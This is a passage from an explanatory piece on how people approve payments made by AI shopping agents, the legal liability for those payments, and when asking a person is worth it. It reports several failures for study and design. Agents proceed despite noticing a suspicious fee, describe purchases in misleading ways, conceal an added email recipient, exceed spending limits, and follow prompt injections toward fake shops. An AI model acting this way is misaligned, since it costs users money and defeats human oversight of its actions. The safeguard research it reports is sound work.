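A request from a hijacked agent is the easiest problem to recognise, and a fraudulent seller is the hardest because a fake shop's name and prices can look just like an honest shop's.

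The approval screen should show fees and payees because agents handle them badly. In *ScamWorld*, agents went ahead more often after noticing an added fee or a private payee than after noticing a suspicious web address. One agent wrote that the last step would send a non-refundable fee to a personal account, then wrote that it would confirm the payment. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. A user who saw the words "personal account" might refuse a payment that the agent had accepted despite noticing the same detail.

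### A Link spend request, field by field

The agent fills in most of a Link spend request. Hill explains that the agent provides context so the person can understand the request and approve it. This makes sense, since Link wasn't part of the conversation in which the user asked for a shirt.

- The amount is required. The agent may not know the final price yet, because some checkouts ask for card details before they reveal tax or shipping.

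- The explanation is also required and must be at least 100 characters long. The agent writes it, and the customer reads it when deciding whether to approve. Stripe tells developers that it should name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase.

- The source of the seller's name depends on the type of payment. Link identifies the seller itself when the agent pays through a compatible Stripe checkout or with a token that the seller accepts directly. For one-time card numbers, which are the default, the agent supplies the seller's name and web address.

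- Item lines are optional. Each needs only a name, though the agent can add a quantity, price, description, picture and link.

- Lines that break down the total are optional too. They can separate tax, shipping, fees, discounts and tips.

If the price turns out higher than the approved amount, the agent has to ask for a new approval. This protects the user from being charged more than they agreed to, but it doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right product. Link warns customers that the agent might accidentally buy a different product from the one it first showed them.

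Uncertainty about the final price also gives agents a reason to request a little more than they expect to spend. *Get In, Decide, Prove* assessed 330 online merchants and could determine the full cost from the published terms of only 18. An agent that goes through the checkout will usually learn more about the cost. But if it requests $85 for a $75 shirt to be safe, the user can't tell whether the extra $10 is for shipping or for a fee they would have refused.

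### When the agent is mistaken or misled

Suppose an agent has mistaken "large" for "medium". It might write, "Buying the blue shirt you asked for from SSense. It matches your request and is in stock today at a good price." At 111 characters, this is long enough, but it leaves out the size. The agent hasn't detected its error, so it has no reason to highlight the size. If it wrote "medium blue shirt", an attentive user could catch the mistake.

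If a fake shop convinces an agent that it is SSense, the agent may name SSense as the seller in a card request. The web address is more likely to be accurate, since the agent can copy it from the page, but the user has to notice that it differs slightly from SSense's real one.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much approval decisions depend on who writes the screen. They asked 15 language models to approve or refuse 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones. The models saw either the agent's own description or details that ordinary code had taken from the action. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added an outsider as a second recipient without mentioning it. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all refused it when the screen listed both recipients.

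| What the models saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| Details taken from the action | 98% | 16% |

Most of the false alarms were refusals triggered by filler text that the researchers used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the false alarm rate would have been about 2%.

The agent's description did keep some clues. The models caught 96% of actions involving a lookalike web address because the agent repeated the address. This suggests an honest but deceived agent can still give a user the information needed to spot a fake shop.

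No people took part in the experiment, and about half the actions involved messages or uploads. In many of the harmful cases the agent also concealed what it was doing, whereas a shopping agent will more often make mistakes without hiding them. The 30% is therefore probably too low for ordinary mistakes, and the 98% may be too high for people, who get bored and skip lines. Even with accurate details, the models missed 12% of the attacks that openly replaced one value with another, because some of the new values looked plausible, as a medium shirt would to someone who had asked for a different size.

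### Details that the seller has signed

In the direct mode of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user approves the exact purchase. The seller signs the basket and the trusted surface displays it without using a language model, so the user doesn't rely on the agent's description. The *AP2 Mandates Extension* applies this within the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for online checkouts. Under this extension, the seller's signature covers the items, prices, currency and totals, and the company running the agent must verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user.

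The user therefore sees what the seller will charge, and the agent can't leave out a fee or describe a medium shirt as a large one. The user still depends on the seller to include the relevant facts. The seller must list the items and totals but can leave out return and refund terms. An earlier version of the protocol, described in AP2's *Core Concepts*, also put the delivery destination in the signed basket, which would help a user notice that a parcel was going to a stranger. Link's spend request has no field for the destination.

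The seller's signature shows that the offer hasn't been changed, but it doesn't show that the purchase is the right one. An agent that misunderstood the size will present a correctly signed basket with the wrong size of shirt in it. A fraudulent shop can sign an accurate list of goods that it never intends to send. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* acknowledges that planted text may lead an agent to a bad or malicious product.

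The agent can also influence the user in the chat before the trusted surface appears. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time, even with accurate details displayed next to the explanation, and 5% of the time when the explanation was removed. Removing the explanation made almost no difference for the 15 language models. The researchers did not test whether people behave more like the simulated approver or the language models.

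According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the company that provides the agent may also provide the trusted surface inside the same app. The user then has to trust that company to keep the language model away from the approval screen and make the screen hard to mistake for a chat message.

In February 2025, authorised people at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transfer that differed from what their screens showed, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion to theft. Reading the screens more carefully wouldn't have helped. The trusted surface removes one possible cause of such a mismatch, a language model that misreports the payment, but it can't protect a user if someone tampers with the surface itself.

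Some Link purchases fall between the two designs. Stripe's *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol* describes a process in which the seller sends the agent a definitive basket and total. Stripe instructs the agent to compare these with what the buyer expects, stop if anything differs, and show the buyer the seller, products, quantity and total. The seller supplies accurate details, but they reach the buyer through the agent. If the wallet took them directly from the seller, a confused agent would have less opportunity to get them wrong.

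### The European rule on amount and payee

European law already requires two facts on many approval screens. Strong customer authentication is the European and UK rule that payers prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most electronic payments. For online payments it includes a requirement called dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payment company must:

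- make the payer aware of the amount and the payee;
- produce an approval code that is valid only for that amount and payee;
- treat the code as invalid if either one changes.

The company must also protect the displayed information from tampering. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* has the same requirement to show the amount and payee.

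Suppose a user approves a payment of €75 to SSense. If an attacker then changes the amount to €750 or the payee to another account, the code no longer works, even if the user never read the screen. If the agent had already chosen a more expensive shop, the screen shows that shop and its price, but the user has to notice the mistake. If the agent wrongly chose a medium shirt at the same price, the payee and amount don't reveal the error. They also don't reveal that a seller is fraudulent if it trades under its own name.

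In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, 20% of attacks got past the approver when the screen showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed everything. The researchers assumed how often the approver would overlook each kind of difference, and many of the attacks involved emails, so the results are weak evidence about shoppers. They still illustrate the problem, because the approver couldn't object to an extra recipient that the screen didn't show.

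An agent that mostly buys cheap household goods could make several purchases that the law doesn't require anyone to approve. Payment companies can skip strong customer authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on the running total or the number of payments in a row. They can also skip it for sellers on the payer's trusted list and for some payments they rate as low-risk.

It is also unclear how the rule will apply when nobody is present. Tilbury, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that proving identity often requires a person, for example to scan a fingerprint, but thinks agent payments can comply in some cases. Link has not had to settle the question for European customers, because it accepts only accounts created in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore. Link's rule on higher amounts resembles dynamic linking's requirement on the amount, but its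 treatment of the payee is weaker for card payments, where the agent supplies the name.

### Changes with some evidence behind them

The best-supported change to the approval screen is to take its details from the seller or the payment itself instead of from the agent's description. The evidence comes from language models and simulations, but the reasoning also applies to people, who can't object to a fee that the screen leaves out.

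A second change is to show how the purchase differs from the instruction, for example "You asked for large. This order is for medium." The 15 language models could compare the action with the user's task, and one refused the copied email because the user had never requested the second recipient. Louck and colleagues' payment check, described earlier, also refers spending back to the user if the original instruction didn't authorise it.

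Like American Express's check, such a screen would work only for definite details, such as sizes, dates and totals. It would also have to use the user's own words, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

In *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce*, Khan, Habiba and Khan (2026) describe a similar screen for buying clothes. It lists which items meet the shopper's requirements, what remains uncertain, and what has changed since the shopper saved the plan. They argue that current payment protocols establish who authorised a purchase but don't specify what evidence a person needs to approve it. They haven't yet run their planned experiment comparing the design with an ordinary shop.

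Warnings on suspicious payments have the best evidence from studies of people. In the banking-app experiment, adding risk-based warnings to a screen with prominent cancel buttons made participants much better at telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones. The research on browser warnings also suggests that people take a warning more seriously if it is usually right. A wallet could show the warning signs an agent has found. For example, if the agent has found that the money will go to a personal account, the screen could show that above the price. *ScamWorld* doesn't test whether users would then refuse the payment.

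None of these studies showed shoppers the same bad agent purchase on different screens and counted how many refused it. Asking shoppers what they noticed would not be enough, because noticing a problem may not lead them to refuse. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites experiments in which buyers who had chosen something based on a low initial price tended to keep their choice even after they saw the full price.

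## Who bears the loss once a person has approved

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for Friday the 12th. The agent chooses Friday the 5th instead, and the user approves the nonrefundable $400 booking without noticing the date. The approval didn't prevent the mistaken payment, but it did create a record that the user agreed to pay.

The hotel can use that record to contest a refund claim, the bank to reject the claim, and the agent's provider to answer a complaint. The record helps the user if the charge differs from what they approved, or if they approved nothing.

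Lawyers expect proof to decide many of these disputes. *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, by Wagner and Mushahwar, describes a consumer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair they would never have chosen. It suggests that the hard part may be proving what the consumer authorised. The bank may be unable to help because it can see what the agent spent but not what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

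### Debit cards and bank transfers in the US

Regulation E limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised debit card payment or other electronic transfer from a consumer's account. In its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else started without actual authority and that brought the customer no benefit.

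A user who approved the booking will struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised. The CFPB also counts an incorrect transfer as an error, which might help someone who approved $400 and was charged $440, but it doesn't help someone who was charged the amount they approved for a booking on the wrong Friday.

If an agent exceeds its limits, the customer will usually still have to pay. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives a card or login to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. This liability lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Disconnecting an agent in its app may not count as telling the bank, so it is safer to notify the bank as well.

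In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the law firm Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the position between customer and bank largely settled. That seems a little overconfident, because the CFPB's comment refers to a person, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* notes that courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky", and lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* said that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law. Still, Goodwin's reading will probably prevail, because a court could treat the company running the agent as the person who received access.

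A missing approval doesn't automatically make a payment unauthorised either. If the user gave the agent a bank login and the agent paid without asking, the bank could argue that the agent had merely exceeded its authority.

The customer's position is much better if a thief made the payment. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits:

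- A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50.
- A customer who reports it later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the fraud, can lose up to $500.
- After those 60 days, there is no cap on further fraudulent transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.
- If the fraud didn't involve a lost or stolen card or other means of access, the customer owes nothing for transfers within the 60 days.

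A payment caused by prompt injection could count as authorised or unauthorised. If planted text makes an agent reveal a card number and an attacker uses it, the payment resembles the CFPB's examples of unauthorised transfers, which include a hacker stealing account details from a company the customer trusted. If the text instead leads the agent to buy from the attacker's shop, the payment comes from software that the customer allowed to pay. The bank then has a better argument for refusing a refund, although the customer may be no more at fault.

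Carelessness doesn't raise the liability caps. Someone who writes a PIN on a debit card could therefore lose $50 if a thief uses it, while someone who overlooks a date on an approval screen loses $400.

### Credit cards in the US

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*. But if the cardholder gives the card to someone who then exceeds the authority they were given, the cardholder is liable, as with a debit card.

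The authority can also be implied or apparent, and state law decides whether it exists. When Operator bought eggs in 2025, Fowler had not approved any purchase, but he had given the agent logins to shops that had his credit cards on file. He could have argued that the agent had no authority to pay, and the card issuer could have argued that the agent had some authority and exceeded it. If the service had required approval for every payment, the missing approval would have strengthened Fowler's argument.

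Credit card users are also protected against sellers' mistakes. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Examples include the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. Complaints about the quality of goods the buyer accepted don't qualify.

The procedure works like this:

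1. The cardholder sends a written notice within 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. They don't have to contact the seller first.
2. The issuer acknowledges the notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute.
3. The issuer investigates and resolves the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most.
4. Until then, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report it as overdue.

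This would help if the hotel had no room for the user on the 5th. It probably wouldn't help if the hotel kept the room ready and the user had wanted the 12th, because the hotel did what it had agreed to do.

Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise with the card issuer some of the claims they have against a seller. The main conditions, according to the CFPB, are that the purchase must usually exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of their address, and that the cardholder must first try to settle with the seller. Where an online purchase takes place depends on state law. Even if the hotel booking meets these conditions, the user still needs a valid claim against the hotel, and the agent's mistake doesn't provide one.

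### The $400 booking under both rules

The table shows how much of the $400 the user would lose if the hotel refused a refund and the bank gave only the protection these regulations require. In the second row, the $300 limit was only an instruction to the agent, so the payment token didn't enforce it.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| User approved the wrong date | $400 | $400 |
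| Agent ignored a $300 limit | $400 | $400 |
| Thief used copied card details online | $0 | $0 if reported within 60 days of the statement |
| Hotel had no room for the user | $0 | $400 |

The type of card matters most when the seller is at fault. *Disputed Territory* (2020), by the credit union trade group NAFCU, points out that customers can recover money for undelivered goods under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, but not under Regulation E, which covers debit cards. A credit card user can also keep the $400 during the investigation, while a debit card user has already paid.

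The user loses the same amount whether they approved a mistaken payment or the agent ignored a limit they had set. In both cases the user gave the agent a way to pay, which is usually enough for the bank to refuse a refund. The approval record matters more when the user denies giving the agent any authority or tries to recover the money from the agent's provider.

### Business transfers

Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. Instead, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs companies' payment orders and wire transfers. According to Goodwin, a company and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it.

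Suppose a company's AI agent has the digital certificate and code that the payment procedure requires, and it sends $40,000 to the wrong supplier. If a manager approved the transfer, the company is bound by the payment. The company will usually still be bound if nobody approved it, or if the agent exceeded a $10,000 limit that existed only in its instructions.

The bank therefore has to prove that it followed the procedure, and may not need proof that a manager consented. A company that wants its managers' approval to count should get the bank to include it in the procedure, for example by requiring a second person to confirm transfers above $10,000. If the bank then skipped that confirmation, it would have trouble relying on the procedure.

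Regulation Z's $50 cap on unauthorised use also covers business credit cards, although a company with at least ten employee cards from one issuer can agree to accept more liability. But the billing-error procedure applies only to consumer credit. A café owner whose agent buys the wrong oven on a business card may therefore have fewer rights than someone whose agent books the wrong hotel on a personal card.

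### The UK and EU rules

In the UK, the payer's bank or other payment company generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, according to Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*. But a user who approved a hotel booking for the wrong Friday has probably authorised the payment. The authentication rules tie an approval to the amount and payee, so the bank could show that the user agreed to pay that sum to that hotel, though perhaps not which night the user agreed to.

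The question is harder when the user only sets a spending limit in advance. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month, and so hasn't authorised each individual purchase. Regulators might ask whether the user granted the budget and then whether each payment stayed within it. The company that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility for payments outside the budget.

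A payment can also stay within the limits and still be wrong. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the UK law firm Ashfords, gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. The firm argues that few people would trust agents if users bore the loss from every payment the permissions technically allowed, but that useful services might become too expensive to run if providers had to cover every unexpected result.

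The UK government consulted on changing these rules from 14 July to 6 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026) acknowledges that the current regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. In Question 15, HM Treasury asks how the regulations should adapt, and whether provisions on "authentication and consent of payments transactions, and liability for unauthorised payment transactions, need updating". It doesn't propose an answer on liability.

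The Treasury had already decided to start revoking the regulations on strong customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible rules. An earlier review had found that the existing standards reduced fraud but burdened customers. Pinsent Masons reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has also said that relying on a human for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

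The question about liability mentions only unauthorised payments. More generous refunds for those wouldn't help the user who approved a payment for the wrong Friday, unless the law also changed what counts as consent.

The UK makes one large exception to the idea that whoever approves a payment bears the loss. When a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer, the victim's bank must usually repay the loss, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank covers half of the repayment. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators could treat fraud involving agents similarly. That might protect a user whose agent paid a fake shop, but it wouldn't cover the hotel booking, because nobody committed fraud.

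Freshfields notes that neither the UK's nor the EU's current rules explicitly deal with authentication that a person doesn't initiate. By July 2026, according to HM Treasury, the EU had reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive. Customers can't rely on the new text until EU lawmakers formally adopt it and its provisions take effect.

### Disputing the charge

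Card networks have their own dispute rules, which can give customers more protection than the law requires. When a cardholder says a payment was unauthorised, the issuer generally refunds them and may then recover the money from the seller's bank, and ultimately the seller, through a chargeback. The seller can resist the chargeback by producing enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

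Sellers have a strong reason to want approval records. Goodwin warns that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice may claim they never accepted the goods. The seller usually bears the loss if the claim succeeds, and a seller with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to take card payments.

Better records of who authorised an agent's purchase can also help users. A shop that can't prove authorisation may block agents altogether, so better records could persuade more shops to accept them. But the same records would make it harder for a user to dispute a mistake they had approved.

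### American Express's cover for agent errors

In April 2026 American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which is meant to refund charges caused by an agent's error, including some that ordinary dispute rules might leave the customer to pay. A purchase that didn't match the instructions the user approved beforehand would count as an error, even if the payment itself was valid.

The terms published by American Express include several conditions:

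- The user must have a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express the instructions that the user authenticated.
- The user must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

An eligible customer could recover the full price and other reasonable costs directly caused by the mistake. If the user's authenticated instructions had specified the 12th, the $400 booking for the 5th would seem to qualify. The published terms don't exclude a mistake that the user approved at checkout, but the company hasn't yet released the full terms.

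The cover wouldn't apply if the instructions the user approved already said the 5th. Laurence Booth, who runs Trust Payments and used to work at American Express, welcomed the plan but told ABC Money that establishing what a customer wanted remains one of the hardest questions.

American Express's protection against incorrect AI purchases is less available than Kiplinger suggested in November, when it told readers that American Express was the only credit card provider offering it. The terms that ABC Money quoted in October still described the protection as something for "the future", and American Express can change them at any time.

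### Claims against the agent's provider

If the bank won't refund the booking, the user can try to recover the money from the company that made the mistake. Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies in these disputes between users and agent providers, because the payment laws don't settle them. The outcome depends on the contract, what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

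Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all of the user's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and reach the next plane. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, even though unstated. If the user had approved the itinerary, the provider could reply that the connection time was on the screen.

An approval can hurt the user most by weakening their claim to recover a loss. Suppose the user's contract lets them recover losses when the agent breaks a stated limit. If the agent pays $400 despite a $300 limit, the record supports the user's claim. But if the agent asks first and the user approves $400, the provider can argue that the user raised the limit.

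Contracts may give the user few grounds for a claim. An agent purchase can involve an AI company, a wallet provider, a bank, a seller and outside data providers. Ashfords warns that each may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract makes somebody else responsible. In the US, a contract can't remove a customer's rights under Regulation E, but those rights don't cover a booking the customer authorised.

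Card networks have added duties of their own. Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. A provider that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from Visa, but a customer can still sue the provider for exceeding its authority.

### Whether the record protects the user

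On one reading, approval records protect users by showing what they did not approve. If a wallet can't pay without a fingerprint, a charge with no matching approval suggests something went wrong outside the user's control. If the user approved $400 and the seller took $440, the record shows the difference. Without the record, the user may have only their own account of a conversation with an agent.

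This works best if the record includes what the user saw and the user can get a copy. Goodwin advises providers that they should be able to show what the customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and that a voice prompt or checkbox isn't enough. Wagner and Mushahwar suggest companies check whether their contracts give them access to the agent logs they would need in a dispute. Shoppers rarely get to negotiate such terms, so the provider may hold most of the evidence about its own mistake.

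On the other reading, approval turns the provider's mistake into a payment the user authorised. The agent chose the wrong Friday, but the record makes the $400 look like the user's decision, which puts the user in Elish's moral crumple zone. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger, "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

Painter's warning applies to giving an agent access at all, and the user in the example would probably lose the dispute with the bank even if they had not approved the booking. The objection is stronger in a dispute with the provider. Goodwin says that making users review the terms before each purchase would reduce legal risk more than assuming they agree, but would make the product less attractive. A provider could get that legal benefit even if most users never read the terms.

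A fuller record, with both the instruction to book the 12th and the approval for the 5th, would make the provider's mistake easier to prove, but it would also show that the user missed it. The user could get a refund under American Express's published terms because the booking didn't match the instruction, but would probably still owe the $400 under Regulations E and Z.

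## When asking a person is worth it

Checking the date on the hotel booking would have taken the user a few seconds and saved $400. But most payments are fine, so most checks save nothing. A wallet that asks about every payment takes a little of the user's time on each one to prevent an occasional loss. A short calculation shows roughly when that is worthwhile.

### A rule for a single payment

Asking a person to approve a payment pays when:

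*p* × *L* × *u* × *h* > *c*

- *p* is the chance that a payment which has passed the automated checks is bad.
- *L* is the amount of the payment.
- *u* is the share of that amount the user can't get back.
- *h* is the user's added catch rate, here the share of those remaining bad payments that the user would refuse.
- *c* is the cost of the user's time.

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. If answering takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, *c* is about 8 cents. If *p* is 1%, *h* is 13.6% and the user can recover nothing, asking about a $100 payment prevents an average loss of 13.6 cents, which is more than *c*, so the payment is worth asking about. The break-even amount is about $61, so a $50 payment, where asking prevents an average loss of 6.8 cents, is too small to ask about.

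| *p* | *u* | *h* | Asking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 13.6% | $61 |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | $167 |
| 1% | 30% | 13.6% | $204 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 13.6% | $613 |
| 1% | 100% | 67% | $12 |

The 13.6% is the overall catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and the 5% is roughly how much they added to the classifier's catch rate. So $167 is a better guess than $61 for someone who checks purchases the way those testers checked commands. The last row is for someone who does as well as the players in scalex.dev's game, who caught two-thirds of the threats.

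### Inputs nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have published *p* or *h* for agent payments. The uncertainty about *p* may matter more, because a good automated check can make *p* much smaller. In the earlier example, one payment in 1,000 is bad and a classifier stops 89% of the bad ones, so only about one in 9,000 of the payments it lets through is bad. With *h* at 13.6%, asking a person about those payments is worth it only above about $5,500, which rules out nearly all shopping.

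That example probably overstates how well the classifier would work on payments, since the 89% comes from programming commands. If users count purchases like the short-sleeved shirt as bad, *p* could be far higher than one in 9,000.

There is some evidence about *u*, at least for fraud. In Europe, customers bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, according to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026). Losses from mistakes vary more. A user can often return a shirt for the price of postage, but can't get their money back for a nonrefundable hotel room.

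The right *u* also depends on whose losses count. If a bank refunds 70% of a fraud, the user's break-even amount rises from $61 to $204. The bank bears the refunded 70%, so the break-even amount is still $61 when everyone's losses are counted. A bank and its customer can therefore reasonably disagree about the same prompt, because the customer spends all of the time even though most of the benefit goes to the bank.

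Ten seconds is enough for a glance and a fingerprint. A full minute of reading costs 50 cents, which raises the break-even amount from $61 to $368 unless the extra reading also raises the catch rate. If a user refuses 3% of good payments, and each refusal causes $2 of delay and extra work, these false alarms add an average of 6 cents to the cost of asking. That raises the break-even amount for a ten-second check to about $105.

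### What one more question does to the others

The rule treats each question separately, as if the user gave each one the same attention. But the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session. Each extra question may make the user worse at answering later ones, whether from tiredness or habit.

Imagine an agent that makes ten purchases of $1,000 and fifty of $100 in a month. As before, 1% of them are bad and the user can't recover the money. A user who sees only the ten large requests catches 17% of the bad ones, while a user who sees all sixty catches 10%.

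| | Ask about the 10 large purchases | Ask about all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented on large purchases | $17.00 | $10.00 |
| Loss prevented on small purchases | $0 | $5.00 |
| Cost of the user's time | $0.83 | $5.00 |
| Net benefit | $16.17 | $10.00 |

Each question about a small purchase looks worthwhile on its own, because even at the lower catch rate it prevents 10 cents of losses for 8 cents of the user's time. But asking fifty of them reduces the protection on the large purchases by $7, or 14 cents per question, so the user ends up $6.17 worse off overall.

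A fuller version of the rule adds this cost:

*p* × *L* × *u* × *h* > *c* + Δ*h* × *S*

Here Δ*h* is the amount by which one more question lowers the catch rate, and *S* is the expected unrecoverable loss on all the other payments the user has to judge. The more money those payments involve, the stronger the case for not asking the user about a small one.

A shop, a wallet and a bank might each add a confirmation that seems worth ten seconds of a customer's time. When companies design these prompts separately, they can easily overlook that all of them draw on the same person's attention.

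Requesting approval for safe payments also makes bad requests a smaller share of those the user sees, so the user is more likely to miss them. A wallet that requested approval only for riskier payments would reduce this effect.

The size of these effects for shoppers is unknown. Approving sixty purchases a month means answering two prompts a day, which is much less tiring than answering dozens in one programming session. In the example, asking about every purchase would be the better policy if the catch rate stayed above about 14%.

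### Four kinds of payment

The table applies the original rule to four payments. The values of *p* and *u* are guesses, and a ten-second prompt costs about 8 cents in every case.

| Payment | Amount | *p* | *u* | Loss prevented if *h* is 13.6% | If *h* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program pays another | $0.01 | 1% | 100% | About 0.001 cents | About 0.0005 cents |
| Repeat household order | $60 | 0.2% | 30% | 0.5 cents | 0.2 cents |
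| First purchase from a new shop | $250 | 2% | 50% | 34 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Irreversible business transfer to a new payee | $40,000 | 0.1% | 100% | $5.44 | $2.00 |

Programs may soon make many small payments to each other. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* describes plans to let OpenAI's programming agents buy computing power and access to other software within limits the user sets. If each payment is one cent, asking for approval isn't worth the user's time, even if every payment is bad and the user catches them all, because each check saves at most a cent. Ten thousand such payments total $100, and approving them one at a time would take almost 28 hours at ten seconds each.

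Tiny payments become dangerous when there are many of them, for example if a faulty agent repeats one all night. A cap on the total limits that loss. It also means a person is asked once about $100 instead of ten thousand times about one cent, and $100 is enough to justify ten seconds of their time.

Asking the user to approve a $60 household order from the usual shop wouldn't be worth it. Even if the user caught every bad order, asking would save less than 4 cents on average. Reading a list of forty items would also take much longer than ten seconds. It makes more sense to ask only about changes, such as a new item or a total well above the usual one, because a bad payment is more likely among those orders and the user has less to read.

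A $250 purchase from a new shop passes the test at either catch rate. Reading the request for a full minute would be worthwhile only if the user's added catch rate were at least 20%. That seems plausible for a wrong size or colour but more doubtful for a fake shop, since a third of participants in the banking-app experiment paid the fake laptop seller even though they expected fraud. A warning based on the card network's data would probably help more against fake shops than extra reading time.

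The expected loss on the $40,000 transfer is $40, which justifies much more than a tap on a screen. A manager whose time costs $60 an hour could spend ten minutes phoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice. The call would cost $10, so it would break even if it caught a quarter of the bad transfers.

Software can give that manager better evidence than the agent's description. Since October 2025, payment companies in the euro area have had to offer to check the payee's name on euro transfers, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). A mismatch is a good reason to make the call, though a match doesn't show that the company owes the money.

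### Rules that already skip the question

European payment companies can already skip strong customer authentication for online payments that their software rates as low-risk. Under the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, three conditions apply:

- The amount is within one of the bands in the table below.
- The company's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than the ceiling for the band.
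- A real-time check finds no warning signs, such as abnormal spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk location.

| Payment of up to | Fraud ceiling for cards | Fraud ceiling for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Payments above €500 don't qualify for the exemption. The company calculates its fraud rate by value over 90 days, including both payments that customers authenticated and those that skipped authentication. If the rate goes over the ceiling for a band, the company must tell the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters over the ceiling, it must stop using the exemption for that band until its rate has been back within the ceiling for a quarter.

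The ceilings on card fraud rates get stricter as the payment amount rises, as the rule for asking would suggest. At the ceiling, expected fraud is 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. These amounts are close to the 8 cents that the person's time was worth in the earlier examples. The similarity may be a coincidence, and a company's average fraud rate isn't the risk of any particular payment.

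Wallet companies could copy the way this exemption depends on results. A wallet might stop asking about payments under $60, for example, but have to resume asking if too many of them turned out badly. The European measure counts only unauthorised and fraudulent payments, so it wouldn't count a shirt bought in the wrong size. The wallet would also have to count returns and complaints.

Authentication also differs from judging a purchase because it mainly keeps thieves out. Karl Illing, a payments consultant quoted by The Paypers, said card payments with strong customer authentication had about half the fraud rate of those without it. This comparison could understate the effect of authentication, because companies are supposed to exempt only safer payments. It could also overstate the effect, because payments without authentication may include more sales by merchants outside Europe, where card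 fraud is much more common.

Other exemptions resemble advance limits. For a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, the customer authenticates only when setting up or changing the series and when making the first payment. A €12 monthly subscription qualifies, but a weekly grocery order with a changing total doesn't, unless the customer has put the shop on a list of trusted payees. A payment of up to €30 is exempt only if the earlier ones since the customer last authenticated total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

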